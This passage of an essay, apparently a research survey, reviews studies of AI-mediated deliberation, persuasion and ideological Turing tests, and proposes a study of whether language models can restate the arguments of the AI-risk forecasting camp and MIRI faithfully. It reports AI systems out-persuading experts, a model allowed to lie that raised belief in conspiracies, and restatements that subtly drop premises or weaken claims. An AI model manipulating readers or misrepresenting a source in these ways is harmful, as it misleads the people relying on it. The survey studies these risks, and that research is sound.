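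The experts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

Choosing which propositions are central to a dispute is a judgement of the same kind. If a model tended to pick propositions that a laboratory can test quickly, both camps might accept its list and never notice what was missing. Two opposing camps have more reason than a lone analyst to object to the model's choices, but they would probably notice a bias against one side sooner than a bias that affected both.

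*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) goes further and replaces the opponents with language models that stand in for rival theories. Other software writes candidate models as programs, and a mathematical procedure picks experiments based on how much information they should yield. The researchers ran the system in a simulation with three classic theories of how people sort things into categories. A system like this might find good experiments, but because no human camp takes part, it cannot show whether people come to understand their opponents.

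### Politer conversations about guns

Researchers had tested AI in political conversations several years earlier. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,574 Americans in October 2022 and paired people who wanted stricter gun laws with people who did not. In some pairs, chosen at random, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3. When that person wrote a message of more than four words, the assistant offered three alternatives before the message was sent, and it did so again on every other turn. One restated the partner's main point to show understanding, another acknowledged the partner's view as legitimate, and the third was simply more polite. The writer could send or edit any of these, or keep the original.

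Writers accepted a suggestion about two thirds of the time. When the assistant made at least one suggestion, the partners of people who had it rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, on questions such as whether they had felt "heard and understood". The partners' willingness to respect opponents' right to argue their case rose by 2.5 points, and by about 6 points when the assistant made all four planned suggestions. The people who used the assistant also became more respectful, but did not enjoy the conversation more.

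Participants' views on gun laws shifted slightly, but no more with the assistant than in ordinary chats. Argyle and colleagues welcomed this, since they wanted to improve conversations without pushing people towards a position. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the benefits had lasted.

The trial mainly measured civility and whether people felt understood. A partner can feel understood because GPT-3 summarised their point well, even if the person who clicked on the summary barely read it. To find out whether people understood each other, the researchers would have had to ask each of them to explain the other's position.

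The researchers checked the content of the messages only by topic. Software grouped the messages into subjects such as background checks and school safety, and the rewritten messages covered the same subjects in the same proportions as the originals. A rewrite that changed "background checks save lives" to "background checks do not save lives" would pass this test. The rewritten messages also contained more hedges, which was one of the changes the researchers wanted. Hedges make a conversation friendlier, but they can also lower the confidence a writer expresses. A similar assistant might turn MIRI's "the default outcome" into "something I worry about", and forecasters would probably find the rewritten message more agreeable.

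Writers could refuse a suggestion, which was a good safeguard. Gun owners know what they meant to say about guns, and they saw every new version before their partner did. If a tool restated an absent camp's published essay, the writer would not be there to check that the new version kept their meaning before others read it.

### Group statements and minority views

The Habermas Machine, named after a philosopher who wrote about reaching agreement through reasoned discussion, is a language model that helps groups write a joint statement. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tried it with small groups in the UK on subjects such as Brexit, immigration and universal childcare. Each participant wrote an opinion, and the model combined the opinions into several possible statements. Participants ranked and criticised these. The model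 then wrote revised versions, which participants ranked to choose a winner.

Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, a modest advantage given that 50% would mean no preference, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. The people who judged the statements found the AI's clearer and better at presenting the majority's position, but found no significant difference in how well the two included the minority's. The discussions also left groups less divided. The researchers repeated the exercise in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to reflect the country's population.

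Tessler and colleagues measured liking and change of view, and the judgements about representation came fairly close to measuring fidelity. But a group statement can include someone's position without their reasons. Training also rewarded the model for winning the group's approval. Suppose four forecasters and one MIRI researcher used it. The winning statement might be that AI needs careful monitoring although extinction is unlikely, with a clause noting that one member was more worried. A human mediator might well have written the same thing, but the forecasters would still learn nothing from it about why the MIRI researcher was worried.

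*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a trial in which a model spoke for the minority while groups worked on two business decisions. In one version, the model posted its own counterarguments, which made dissenters feel less isolated and more satisfied. In another, dissenters privately sent their views to the model, which paraphrased them for the group and mixed in its own counterarguments so that nobody could tell who had written what. Dissenters took part more in this version, but they felt less safe and less satisfied.

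The majority discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, so the dissenters watched the group ignore their own opinions. This is a bad sign for translation, which is much closer to relaying someone's views in new words than to inventing counterarguments. The researchers measured participation and feelings. Fidelity was probably not the main problem, since even a perfect paraphrase could have failed if the majority gave no weight to anything a model wrote. Readers could likewise discount a restatement of MIRI's case unless MIRI publicly endorsed it.

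People do not always discount a machine's arguments. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, built a bot that follows a chatroom discussion and adds arguments nobody has raised. In two preregistered, randomized experiments, the bot widened the range of arguments, and telling participants that it was an AI made no significant difference. Perhaps people mind less when a model adds its own argument than when it speaks for a participant.

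Vuk and colleagues measured the variety of arguments both objectively and by asking participants. A wider range could help a group reason, but the bot doesn't have to preserve any particular source's argument. It may also miss the least familiar arguments, as the models in Kim and colleagues' study of essays often did. A bot in a chatroom of forecasters might therefore bring up the familiar danger of misuse but never mention MIRI's point about proxies for the intended goal.

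### Changing minds is a poor test

If forecasters raised their estimates after reading a restatement of MIRI's case, research on persuasion would give good reasons to doubt that they had finally understood it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand and could win £1,000. AI was also nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

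The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from supplying more information faster. After practising against the AI and studying its answers, the experts could match it when it was limited to writing at human speed and length. A forecaster facing a model without those limits might change their view because there were too many points to answer, without understanding any of them well.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was allowed to lie and argued either for or against the theory. The model could raise belief as well as lower it. Participants rated it as more informative and more collaborative when it promoted the conspiracy, so choosing conversations by these ratings would have favored the misleading ones.

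Some results were encouraging. Arguing against the conspiracies produced more of the large changes in belief than arguing for them did, and a later correction undid the effect of the misleading conversations. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. But a model can be accurate about the world without being faithful to its source. A model restating the doom argument for forecasters could use only true statements about AI and still attribute reasons to MIRI that MIRI has never given.

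### From political opinions to technical arguments

The political trials show that a model can make a conversation more pleasant and help a group write a statement most of its members like. There are several reasons to doubt that similar tools would help forecasters and MIRI understand each other.

A summary of a political opinion can usually omit one reason without misrepresenting the view. If someone wants stricter gun laws because of accidents, suicides and school shootings, the summary could leave out accidents. But in a long technical argument, one step may depend on another. MIRI's argument, for example, depends on the step in which proxies for the intended goal diverge from it in a more capable system. If a summary omits that step, readers have no reason to expect the proxies to do any harm, and may reject an argument that MIRI never made.

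Compromise is also less useful in disputes about facts than in disputes about policy. People who want different minimum wages can settle on a figure in between, and a model can help by finding one they all accept. But whether an AI with the wrong goals would resist shutdown is a question about how the system works. If a forecaster and a MIRI researcher agreed on a statement halfway between their answers, neither would learn why the other had answered differently.

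Readers also have more trouble noticing mistakes in technical arguments. Most adults can tell whether a sentence about immigration expresses their opinion, but a forecaster who reads a restatement of MIRI's theory of goals has little to compare it with, so a smooth but wrong version may look as good as a faithful one. High ratings from the receiving camp are therefore weaker evidence that a restatement is faithful when it covers a technical argument than when it covers a political opinion.

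A trial with expert panels suggests that AI can revise technical statements in ways that help experts agree. In a Delphi study, experts rate a list of statements, and the organisers revise those that fall short of agreement. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* describes one on RNA-based medicines. A group of AI agents that had to tie its revisions to published sources rewrote 28 statements, and 24 of them reached consensus after one round, nearly matching the human reviewers. But experts can agree on a revised statement because it is weaker, not only because it is clearer. Each statement also stood alone, so the agents did not have to preserve a chain of reasoning.

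The dispute about faces is a better guide than the political trials because it was between researchers, but it was also unusually easy to settle. The rival explanation fit in a letter of about a page, and both camps accepted experiments and statistics as the way to decide. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* says that adversarial collaborations are probably less effective when the sides disagree about what counts as valid evidence. Much of the quarrel between Yudkowsky and the forecasters is about exactly that. Nobody can run a decisive experiment either, because MIRI's central prediction is about systems that could not safely be tested.

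Heterodox Academy adds that such a dispute may still be worth the effort if the sides can extract empirical claims that both accept as relevant. In the AI risk dispute, as in the one about faces, models could list each camp's propositions and look for those on which the camps predict different results. The 2023 collaboration found few good candidates, but a model might find better ones, especially on smaller questions such as whether systems trained in a certain way start to resist correction as they become more capable. The camps would have to agree beforehand on what each answer would mean, and MIRI would have to confirm that the proposition being tested was its own.

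## Tests of fidelity judged by members of a community

MIRI's researchers could read a restatement of their view and approve it, but their approval is weak evidence of fidelity if they would also have approved a vaguer or more flattering version. In several existing tests, community members do more than approve a text. The tests' inventors mostly wanted to measure how well people understand each other, so the tests need some adapting before they can show whether a text preserves an argument.

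### Restating a view to its holder's satisfaction

In 1951 the psychotherapist Carl Rogers proposed that people in a quarrel restate what the other person has just said, to that person's satisfaction, before putting their own case. Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who studied conflict, took up this rule in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) and added that a debater should then look for the conditions under which the opponent's position would be true. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a higher standard when he advised restating a position so well that its holder replies, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way" (quoted in Brand, Brady and Stafford, *The Ideological Turing Test*, 2025).

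The only judge is the person whose view is being restated, and the restatement passes if they recognise it as theirs. This test catches gross errors quickly. Ngo would have found out what Yudkowsky meant by a "miracle" as soon as he tried to say it back to him. The test also suits an argument that only one person holds, whereas most other tests need many judges.

People may accept an incomplete restatement of their argument because they have the whole argument in mind and fill the gaps without noticing. A MIRI researcher might accept "you think AI systems will pursue goals we didn't intend", but a forecaster who read only that sentence would learn very little. Dennett's wording creates another problem, because a restatement that makes people wish they had thought of it is probably a steelman, an improved version of their argument. People may also reject an accurate restatement because it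 makes a weak premise easy to see.

In conversation, someone restating another person's argument can keep trying until that person is satisfied, so the final approval doesn't show how good the first attempt was. For a language model, the first attempt matters most because it is usually the one readers see.

### Caplan's ideological Turing test

Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, once said that liberals can give a coherent account of what conservatives think, but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. The remark, quoted in Matuschak's *Ideological Turing test*, provoked the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan to propose a test in 2011. According to LessWrong, Caplan offered to join five liberals with doctorates in social science in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would then join five libertarians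 and be questioned by libertarian readers in the same way. The ideological Turing test is named after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person.

If the readers can't tell who is pretending, each of the six should get about a sixth of the votes, so Caplan could pass even if 17% of the readers identified him as the pretender. To pass, he would have to answer unexpected questions and sound as well informed as people who had spent years in the field. Most later versions of the test are easier in both respects.

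Matuschak also describes a version in which each side fills in a survey and then guesses the other side's answers. This is simple to score and shows exactly where someone goes wrong. But surveys mostly record conclusions, so a forecaster could guess that MIRI puts the probability of extinction above 90% without knowing any of its reasons.

Leah Libresco, a blogger who was then an atheist, ran the test with Christians and atheists later in 2011. Contributors answered one set of questions sincerely and another as a member of the other side would, and the blog's readers guessed which answers were sincere. Each contributor wrote both kinds of answer, so one could check whether readers doubted a person's imitation more than the same person's real opinions. However, people who volunteer to argue about religion on a blog have probably heard the other side's case many times, so their success would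 be weak evidence that ordinary believers could do the same.

### Democrats and Republicans in 100 words

*Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, by Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols, reports a much larger study, run in 2019, that used short written statements. 902 Democrats and Republicans each wrote at least 100 words on why they belonged to their party, but a random half had to pretend to belong to the other one. All the writers could earn a bonus by convincing most of their readers that they were sincere. Another 746 partisans each read 16 statements and could earn up to $4 for guessing which were genuine.

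Democratic readers did no better than chance at telling real Democrats from Republicans pretending to be Democrats, and Republican readers did no better than chance at the equivalent task for their own party. Readers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, and strong partisans were as good at writing and judging statements as moderate ones. Mastroianni and colleagues conclude that the parties seem to understand each other about as well as they understand themselves.

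That may be too generous. Readers were no better at judging statements from their own party than from the other one, although they presumably knew their own party better. Perhaps 100 words were too few for that knowledge to help. A commenter pointed out that anyone can write "I am a Republican", doubted that a paragraph was very different, and thought a proper Turing test would let the judges ask why the writer believed these things. Another reader, who tried an online version, recognised a genuine statement because it was long and rambling and included a local anecdote, features unrelated to Republican or Democratic arguments.

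A statistical model told the genuine statements from the fake ones about 70% of the time, and software that also used an early language model did better, so whether a fake passes depends on who is judging. Mastroianni and colleagues also gave the task to ChatGPT in May 2024, and it accepted even more fakes than people did. Today's models may be better judges, but someone would have to check this before using them in place of a camp's members.

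Human readers, too, judged statements genuine too often, so it is not enough to count how many imitations fool people. Researchers can separate discernment from gullibility with a measure called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(share of genuine statements judged genuine) − *z*(share of imitations judged genuine)

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If 60% of imitations fool the judges and the judges also accept 60% of the genuine statements, *d′* is 0 and they can't tell the two apart. If they instead accept 80% of the genuine statements, *d′* is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.6, which means they can. Testing a restatement of MIRI's argument on its members therefore requires mixing in some statements that MIRI wrote.

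How well people can pass as members of the other side may also depend on the topic. Mastroianni and colleagues mention a study by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the American health insurance law. A person may know each party's slogans without knowing why anyone opposes a particular law.

### Rating agreement

Brand and colleagues asked raters how much they agreed with a reason instead of having them guess which side its writer was on. They recruited 600 people, 100 from each side of three British disputes, and asked each person for three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people rated the reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) without knowing which side the writers were on. Each reason received ratings from ten people on each side.

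An imitation passed the absolute criterion if a real member of the other side agreed or strongly agreed with it. It passed the relative criterion if its rating was at least as high as the average, rounded to the nearest whole number, for reasons from real members.

| Writers | Side they imitated | Average rating of genuine reasons | Average rating of imitations | Passed (absolute) | Passed (relative) |
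|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Against Covid-19 vaccines | For | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| For Covid-19 vaccines | Against | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Leave voters | Remain voters | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remain voters | Leave voters | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

The vegans' results show why the test needs genuine reasons for comparison. Non-vegans rated even their own side's reasons only 4.49, which rounds to 4, "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan's imitation could match that rating without anyone agreeing with it. Judged by the absolute criterion alone, vegans would have seemed to understand their opponents very badly.

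Imitations scored lower than genuine reasons in all six groups, though sometimes only slightly. Brand and colleagues see this as evidence of considerable mutual understanding, but they leave open whether the pass rates are surprisingly high or low. Many genuine reasons would also miss a threshold set at the average.

The researchers' editing also helped some of the imitators. They put every reason into the first person and removed sarcasm and insults, so a remark about "idiots" became "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". This is sensible in a test of content, but it hid from the raters that some of the writers could not describe their opponents without mocking them.

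Another problem with using agreement to measure fidelity is that it favors popular reasons, whether or not they are good. Brand and colleagues designed the test to reward knowledge of the reasons people commonly give. Nearly everyone at MIRI would agree that careless companies could build dangerous AI, and so would many forecasters, while an accurate account of one researcher's unusual argument might get a much lower rating. The test also collects reasons one at a time, so it can't show whether a writer knows how they fit together.

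Writers who passed tended to think better of their opponents. In the dispute about veganism, 70% of those who met the absolute criterion rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed it. For the relative criterion, the figures were 58% and 56%. People who said they often read about the subject or discussed it with opponents were no more likely to pass, and on veganism they were less likely to meet the absolute criterion. A forecaster who has read a lot about the doom camp may therefore be no better at stating its case than one who has read little.

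In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) tested whether imitating opponents reduces hostility towards them. They had 203 people defend either their own side or the opposite one, in a debate or in writing. Reducing hostility is a different goal from fidelity, since someone could become friendlier after arguing for a position that no opponent holds.

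### The imitation game

Collins and Evans developed a version in which the judges set the questions. Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019) describe the basic game in *Groups and Individuals*. A judge from the community questions a genuine member and a pretender without knowing which is which. The genuine member answers as themselves and does not try to sound typical. The judge compares the answers and decides who is genuine, and the researchers can later send the same transcript to more judges. Evans and colleagues advise judges to ask for reasons and explanations, because one-word answers seldom reveal the pretender.

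The identification ratio summarises the judges' decisions:

identification ratio = (correct identifications − incorrect identifications) ÷ all judgements

The ratio is the number of correct judgements minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the total number of judgements, including "unsure". Suppose a language model imitates a MIRI researcher, and 20 people from MIRI read its answers beside a colleague's. If 11 identify the model, 4 mistake the colleague for the model and 5 are unsure, the ratio is (11 − 4) ÷ 20, or 0.35. A ratio of 1 means that every judge identified the model, and a ratio near 0 means that the judges did no better than chance.

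A ratio of 0 can arise because everyone is unsure, or because 10 judges are right and 10 are wrong. In the second case the judges believe they can see a difference, and it would be worth asking them what the difference is. Small samples are also unreliable. If 20 judges choose at random, the ratio has a standard deviation of 1/√20, or 0.22, so even a ratio of 0.35 could be luck. With 200 judges the standard deviation falls to 0.07. Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016) reports that a main aim of the project's early fieldwork was to find a sample size that gives stable ratios.

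### Collins among the physicists

In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) describes playing the game himself after about a decade among gravitational wave physicists. A physicist in the field set seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist answered. Nine other physicists read the answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which set was his, and two thought he was the real physicist. The identification ratio was (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or −0.22.

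Collins and Evans acknowledge several limits on the test. The organisers banned mathematical questions and did not ask personal ones, such as who had supervised a player's doctorate. They also removed obvious signs of style, and the judges had to concentrate on substance. A pass shows only that Collins could discuss the physics as well as a physicist under those rules.

The ban on mathematics is the most controversial of these rules. *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of a book by Collins and Evans, reports their defence that physicists do not use mathematics when they talk in meetings or referee papers. The reviewer asked an experimental physicist in the field, who said that mathematics was central to the work. A similar rule could ruin a test of the forecasting camp's arguments, because someone who can talk fluently about base rates might pass without knowing how an eleventh harmless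 invention should change Freitas-Groff's estimate.

Collins took another test in 2015, after several years of spending less time with the physicists. Three gravitational wave physicists, three other physicists from the same department and two social scientists who knew his work also answered its eight new questions. Markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points, so the maximum score was 32.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
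|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The gravitational wave physicists rated Collins's answers close to those of their own colleagues and well above everyone else's. Social scientists with no special knowledge gave all four groups nearly the same mark, so their approval would have been worthless. One of two outside physicists who later marked the answers did so almost at random. Forecasters judging a restatement of MIRI's theory of goals would have the same trouble telling a good answer from a bad one.

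Collins also found a mistake in his own marking. One question asked why engineers would put a detector underground. He thought the main reason was that wind changes the density of the air and so its gravitational pull on the mirrors. He concluded that the physicists had all got it wrong. His answer had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since found that tiny seismic ripples in the ground were the serious problem. A language model with outdated knowledge of a camp could likewise mark the camp's current view wrong.

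### One answer at a time

In the standard game, a mediocre imitation may win because the genuine member happened to answer badly. Some judges also ask harder questions than others. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) tried to remove both problems in *The Modified Imitation Game*, a study of blindness. Eight blind and eight sighted people described what they think about when they cross a street, once as themselves and once as if they belonged to the other group. The judges read one description at a time and decided whether it was genuine. This design loses the best feature of Caplan's, which is that judges can ask questions.

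In an earlier game, blind people imitated sighted people better than sighted people imitated them, probably because blind people spend their lives hearing sighted people talk, while few sighted people know many blind people. Members of a small research camp might similarly know the majority's arguments better than the majority knows theirs. Brand and colleagues thought that vegans and vaccine refusers might have this advantage, but found no evidence of it.

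### Sounding like a member

A restatement of MIRI's argument for forecasters is supposed to sound like a forecaster wrote it. A good one will fail any test that asks MIRI's researchers to spot an outsider, because they will see that none of them wrote it. A text full of MIRI's favourite phrases could pass even if it left out the step from training to unintended goals. The organisers of Collins's test partly addressed this problem by editing for style and telling the judges to consider only substance. The judges of a restatement would need similar instructions and a list of the claims, and the links between them, to look for.

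Members may also disagree about what their community's view is. Evans and colleagues point out that varied groups are easier to imitate, because many answers seem plausible. A pretender could give almost any P(doom) up to Christiano's and still pass as a forecaster, but someone pretending to come from MIRI would have a much narrower range to choose from.

One remedy is to have several genuine members agree on an answer. Evans and colleagues compared teams with individuals in 84 games in which men pretended to be women and women pretended to be men. Pretenders of both sexes did worse when teams set the questions and wrote the genuine answers. The researchers had expected this because a team can leave out atypical answers and discard questions that would not distinguish men from women.

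A group's shared picture of itself is usually narrower than its members' experiences. A panel from MIRI could agree on a standard version of the doom argument and then reject a faithful restatement of Yudkowsky's own. Whoever runs the test has to decide whether the restatement is meant to represent one person's argument or the camp's. If it is one person's, that person should have the final say on what the argument means.

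Members' preferences can mislead as well. If a model turns an awkward argument into an elegant one, MIRI's researchers may feel that it expresses what they meant. A guessing test does not prevent this mistake, because a polished imitation may seem more authentic than a hasty statement by a real member. It would help to ask the judges to mark any claim in the restatement that they did not already believe, or that they believed for a different reason.

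### "Complete and honest" tests

The LessWrong post *On passing Complete and Honest Ideological Turing Tests (CHITTs)* proposes a much harder version. The imitator may not leave out relevant information, use other rhetorical tricks, or make the other side look irrational. The imitation must also survive very long debates with expert questioners and include an answer to every argument the imitator would personally use against the view.

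The post claims that nobody can pass this test without accepting that the other side is rational from some perspective. The imitator must also have no knockdown argument against that perspective, because the experts could use it and the imitator would have no reply. If this is right, a forecaster who could pass as a member of MIRI under these rules would have to admit that MIRI's position is at least reasonable.

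A commenter replied that this confuses understanding a view with being unable to refute it. Some people would give up their position if they heard a certain argument, and others have no good answer to that argument. Then nobody could pass the complete and honest test for that position, however well they understood it. Caplan's test was only meant to check understanding. Another commenter noted that the experts would also need to recognise a bad argument.

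The first commenter is right that a faithful answer to an objection is whatever MIRI's researchers would really say, even if it is weak. But two of the conditions are worth keeping. One penalises leaving out a premise, which ordinary imitation tests do not do. The other requires long questioning by experts, which is the best way to find out whether a fluent summary reflects understanding.

### Applying a view to a new case

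A more direct way to test content is to ask what a view implies about something its holders have never discussed. Asghari and Biały did this with two political philosophers in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*. John Rawls held that inequalities are just only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the worst-off benefit as much as possible. Robert Nozick held that any distribution is just if people acquired and exchanged their holdings without violating anyone's rights.

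Asghari and Biały asked seven language models to imagine a world of conscious geometric shapes and say what would make it just, according to Rawls or Nozick. In this world, shapes with fewer angles find it easier to join the Highest Council, and no shape chooses its number of angles. The researchers found no sign that anyone had connected either philosopher with such a world before, so the models could not simply repeat a published answer. They marked the responses like student essays, with separate judgements for recalling the theory, applying it and reflecting on the answer.

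All seven models recalled Rawls's theory, but only five applied it properly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's proposals, for example, were not specifically Rawlsian. Four models recalled Nozick's theory and four applied it, though not the same four. Llama 3.3 70B recalled it correctly but then recommended a policy of non-discrimination, which is not one of Nozick's concepts. The smallest Qwen model attributed one of Rawls's principles to Nozick. A test of summaries alone would have missed some of these failures.

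QwQ-32B, an early model that generates reasoning before its conclusion, gave the best answers. Applying Rawls, it first proposed compensation for shapes with many angles. It then corrected this, because Rawls allows an advantage that also helps the worst-off. A council of triangles might therefore be acceptable if its policies benefited hexagons. Someone who had only memorised that Rawls favours equality would be unlikely to think of this. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better.

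A bad restatement can pass by reaching the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Gemma 2 27B recalled Nozick poorly but applied the theory correctly, so the marker needs to see the reasoning as well as the answer. A good restatement can also fail if the case has no clear answer. Nozick's theory is mainly about who is entitled to own what, and its implications for seats on a council are not obvious. QwQ's answer included the words "a bit stuck" for this reason, and a marker who wanted a firm verdict might have penalised it.

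The result of a test also depends on who marks the answers. Asghari and Biały used their own understanding of the theories as the standard, and they admit that a conversational answer can seem more thoughtful than a list of bullet points. Rawls and Nozick are dead, so they cannot correct the marking. MIRI's researchers could answer a new question themselves before reading a model's answer, which would make it harder for a fluent answer to influence them.

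None of these studies had the holders of a view judge a language model's statement of it. People wrote the imitations in the studies of partisans and physicists, and scholars marked the models' answers about justice. Participants in the Habermas Machine trials judged text written by a model, but they ranked statements of a group's position by preference. Ordinary partisans can pass a 100-word test, so a current model probably could too, but passing would reveal little about whether it can restate MIRI's argument. An easy way to start collecting better evidence would be to count and classify the corrections that CONSIDER's users make to its summaries of their views.

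## A test for the forecasting and doom camps

No published study appears to have asked members of both AI risk camps to judge restatements written by people alongside those written by a language model. A study could do this by combining the existing tests of understanding with methods from machine translation and medical trials. The numbers in this design are planning figures, not results.

### Choosing the arguments

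The organisers would collect about two dozen arguments from each camp, each a few hundred words long. Half could come from published exchanges in which people had already pressed each other for details. In December 2022, for example, Christiano discussed alignment in writing with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour expected AI companies to put 1–5% of their investment into alignment, and Christiano expected 5–50%. But Alfour worried more that the money would not produce effective research, because researchers get so little feedback on whether they are making progress. A careless restatement might omit this larger worry even if it reported the percentages correctly.

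*Dialogue*, an unedited exchange from 2026, is another candidate because its participants were trying to make their disagreements more precise. One participant, the AI safety researcher known as davidad, once believed that an AI with superhuman abilities in every field would also be superhumanly moral. Davidad now thinks that an AI can be capable without being moral, but that in practice the most efficient way to become capable involves learning human concepts, including goodness. A restatement could easily attribute the old view to davidad. Much of the exchange is moral philosophy, so only a few passages would suit the study.

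Liv Boeree has also shared an "anti-debate" on AI regulation in which Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball had to steelman each other's views. Each restated an opponent's views, but a steelman may improve on the original, so the organisers should use only the opening statements.

The other half of the arguments should be new and unpublished, because a model may do well on a familiar text by reproducing memorized material. In *INVAR-Agri*, Oksanen (2026) trained a small language model to translate farm machinery manuals into English. Training raised its score for similarity to the official English version from 52.6 to 83.0 on text close to the training manuals, but only from 48.5 to 50.6 on new text. The share of new-text translations that another model judged to have the right meaning fell from about 81% to 68%.

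A model trained on a lot of MIRI's writing might similarly restate a well-known essay accurately and a new argument badly. Each new text should therefore include a claim that departs from the camp's usual view, because a model that relies on memory will tend to replace that claim with the usual view.

### Four versions and two groups of judges

Each argument would exist in four versions: the original and three restatements, written by another member of the source camp, a member of the receiving camp, and a model. The people and the model would get the same instructions, length limit and list of the author's definitions. If neither the source camp's writer, who knows the argument best, nor the receiving camp's writer, who knows the readers best, can produce a version that is both faithful and clear, we would learn little about models if the model also failed. Several people from each camp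 should share the writing so that one unusually good or bad writer doesn't determine the result.

Members of the source camp would judge fidelity, and members of the receiving camp would judge clarity. The table shows the possible results when the argument is MIRI's and the readers are forecasters.

| | Forecasters find it clear | Forecasters find it unclear |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI finds it faithful | The restatement works | The restatement is accurate but may help no more than the original |
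| MIRI finds it unfaithful | Forecasters learn the wrong argument and have no reason to suspect it | The restatement fails, but forecasters probably notice that something is wrong |

The restatements need judges from both camps. Forecasters alone would give a clear but misleading version the same marks as a clear and faithful one, and MIRI's researchers alone would give high marks to a version that merely repeated MIRI's vocabulary.

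The fidelity judges should mark each claim separately, along with the links between claims. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) found signs that people who give a whole summary a single verdict often call it faithful when most of its sentences are. They used five language models to check the sentences of summaries in four collections. In two collections, people's verdicts matched the average of the sentence scores better than the strict rule that one unfaithful sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, whichever model did the checking. In the other two, the average was the better match for three of the five models. Zhang and colleagues then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had rejected in summaries that people had called faithful, and confirmed that 61 were errors.

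A restatement with nine accurate claims and one reversed premise is 90% accurate, but its conclusion may no longer follow. Before anyone restates an argument, its author should mark the claims that the conclusion depends on. A restatement should fail if it gets any of these wrong.

The clarity judges could follow the procedure in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), in which 15 avid readers compared human and AI translations of whole excerpts from novels and other books, then compared them again passage by passage after a day's break. Forecasters who did the same might discover that an argument they had found easy to read contains a step they cannot explain.

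### Questions that turn on fine distinctions

Readers can think they understand an argument when they don't, so they should also answer questions about it. *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) uses question answering in a similar way to evaluate translated paragraphs. Members of the source camp would write the questions from the original, without seeing any restatement, and choose ones that someone with only a general idea of the argument would get wrong. Two questions about the 2022 discussion might be:

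1. Suppose AI companies spent 30% of their investment on alignment. Would this remove most of Alfour's pessimism? (No, because he doubts that the money would produce effective research.)
2. Christiano proposes using AI systems to help people evaluate another AI's plans. Is this mainly meant to deal with an AI that behaves well only until it can safely pursue its own aims? (No. He lists that as a separate problem, and the assistants are meant to improve the evaluations.)

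Other members of the source camp would answer the questions from the original, and the organisers would drop any question on which those members disagreed. Some forecasters would answer without reading anything, which would identify questions people can get right by guessing.

Each forecaster should read four different arguments, one in each version, because reading one version of an argument would help them answer questions about another. The organisers would rotate which argument each forecaster reads in which version. The versions would be compared for clarity afterwards.

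Raising the share of correct answers from 50% to 60% is a reasonable target. Detecting that difference takes about 385 independent answers for each of the two versions being compared. If every forecaster answered six questions per argument, about 97 forecasters would be enough, even allowing for differences in how good they are at such questions. The number could be lower because each forecaster reads every kind of version, so these differences partly cancel.

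### Planted errors

Fidelity judges might approve a restatement because it is accurate or because they read it carelessly. To find out which, the organisers would plant errors in some of the human restatements. Oksanen did this with translated manuals, changing one thing at a time, such as a number, a negation, an obligation or a condition. The table gives some equivalents for arguments about AI.

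| What changes | Sound restatement | Restatement with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| A condition | Extinction is likely unless governments intervene | Extinction is likely |
| The confidence | The chance is above 90% | The chance is substantial |
| How the premises combine | Safety requires every developer to succeed | Safety requires one developer to succeed |
| A central claim | Inspecting one AI would miss planning spread across several systems | Inspecting one AI would reveal planning spread across several systems |

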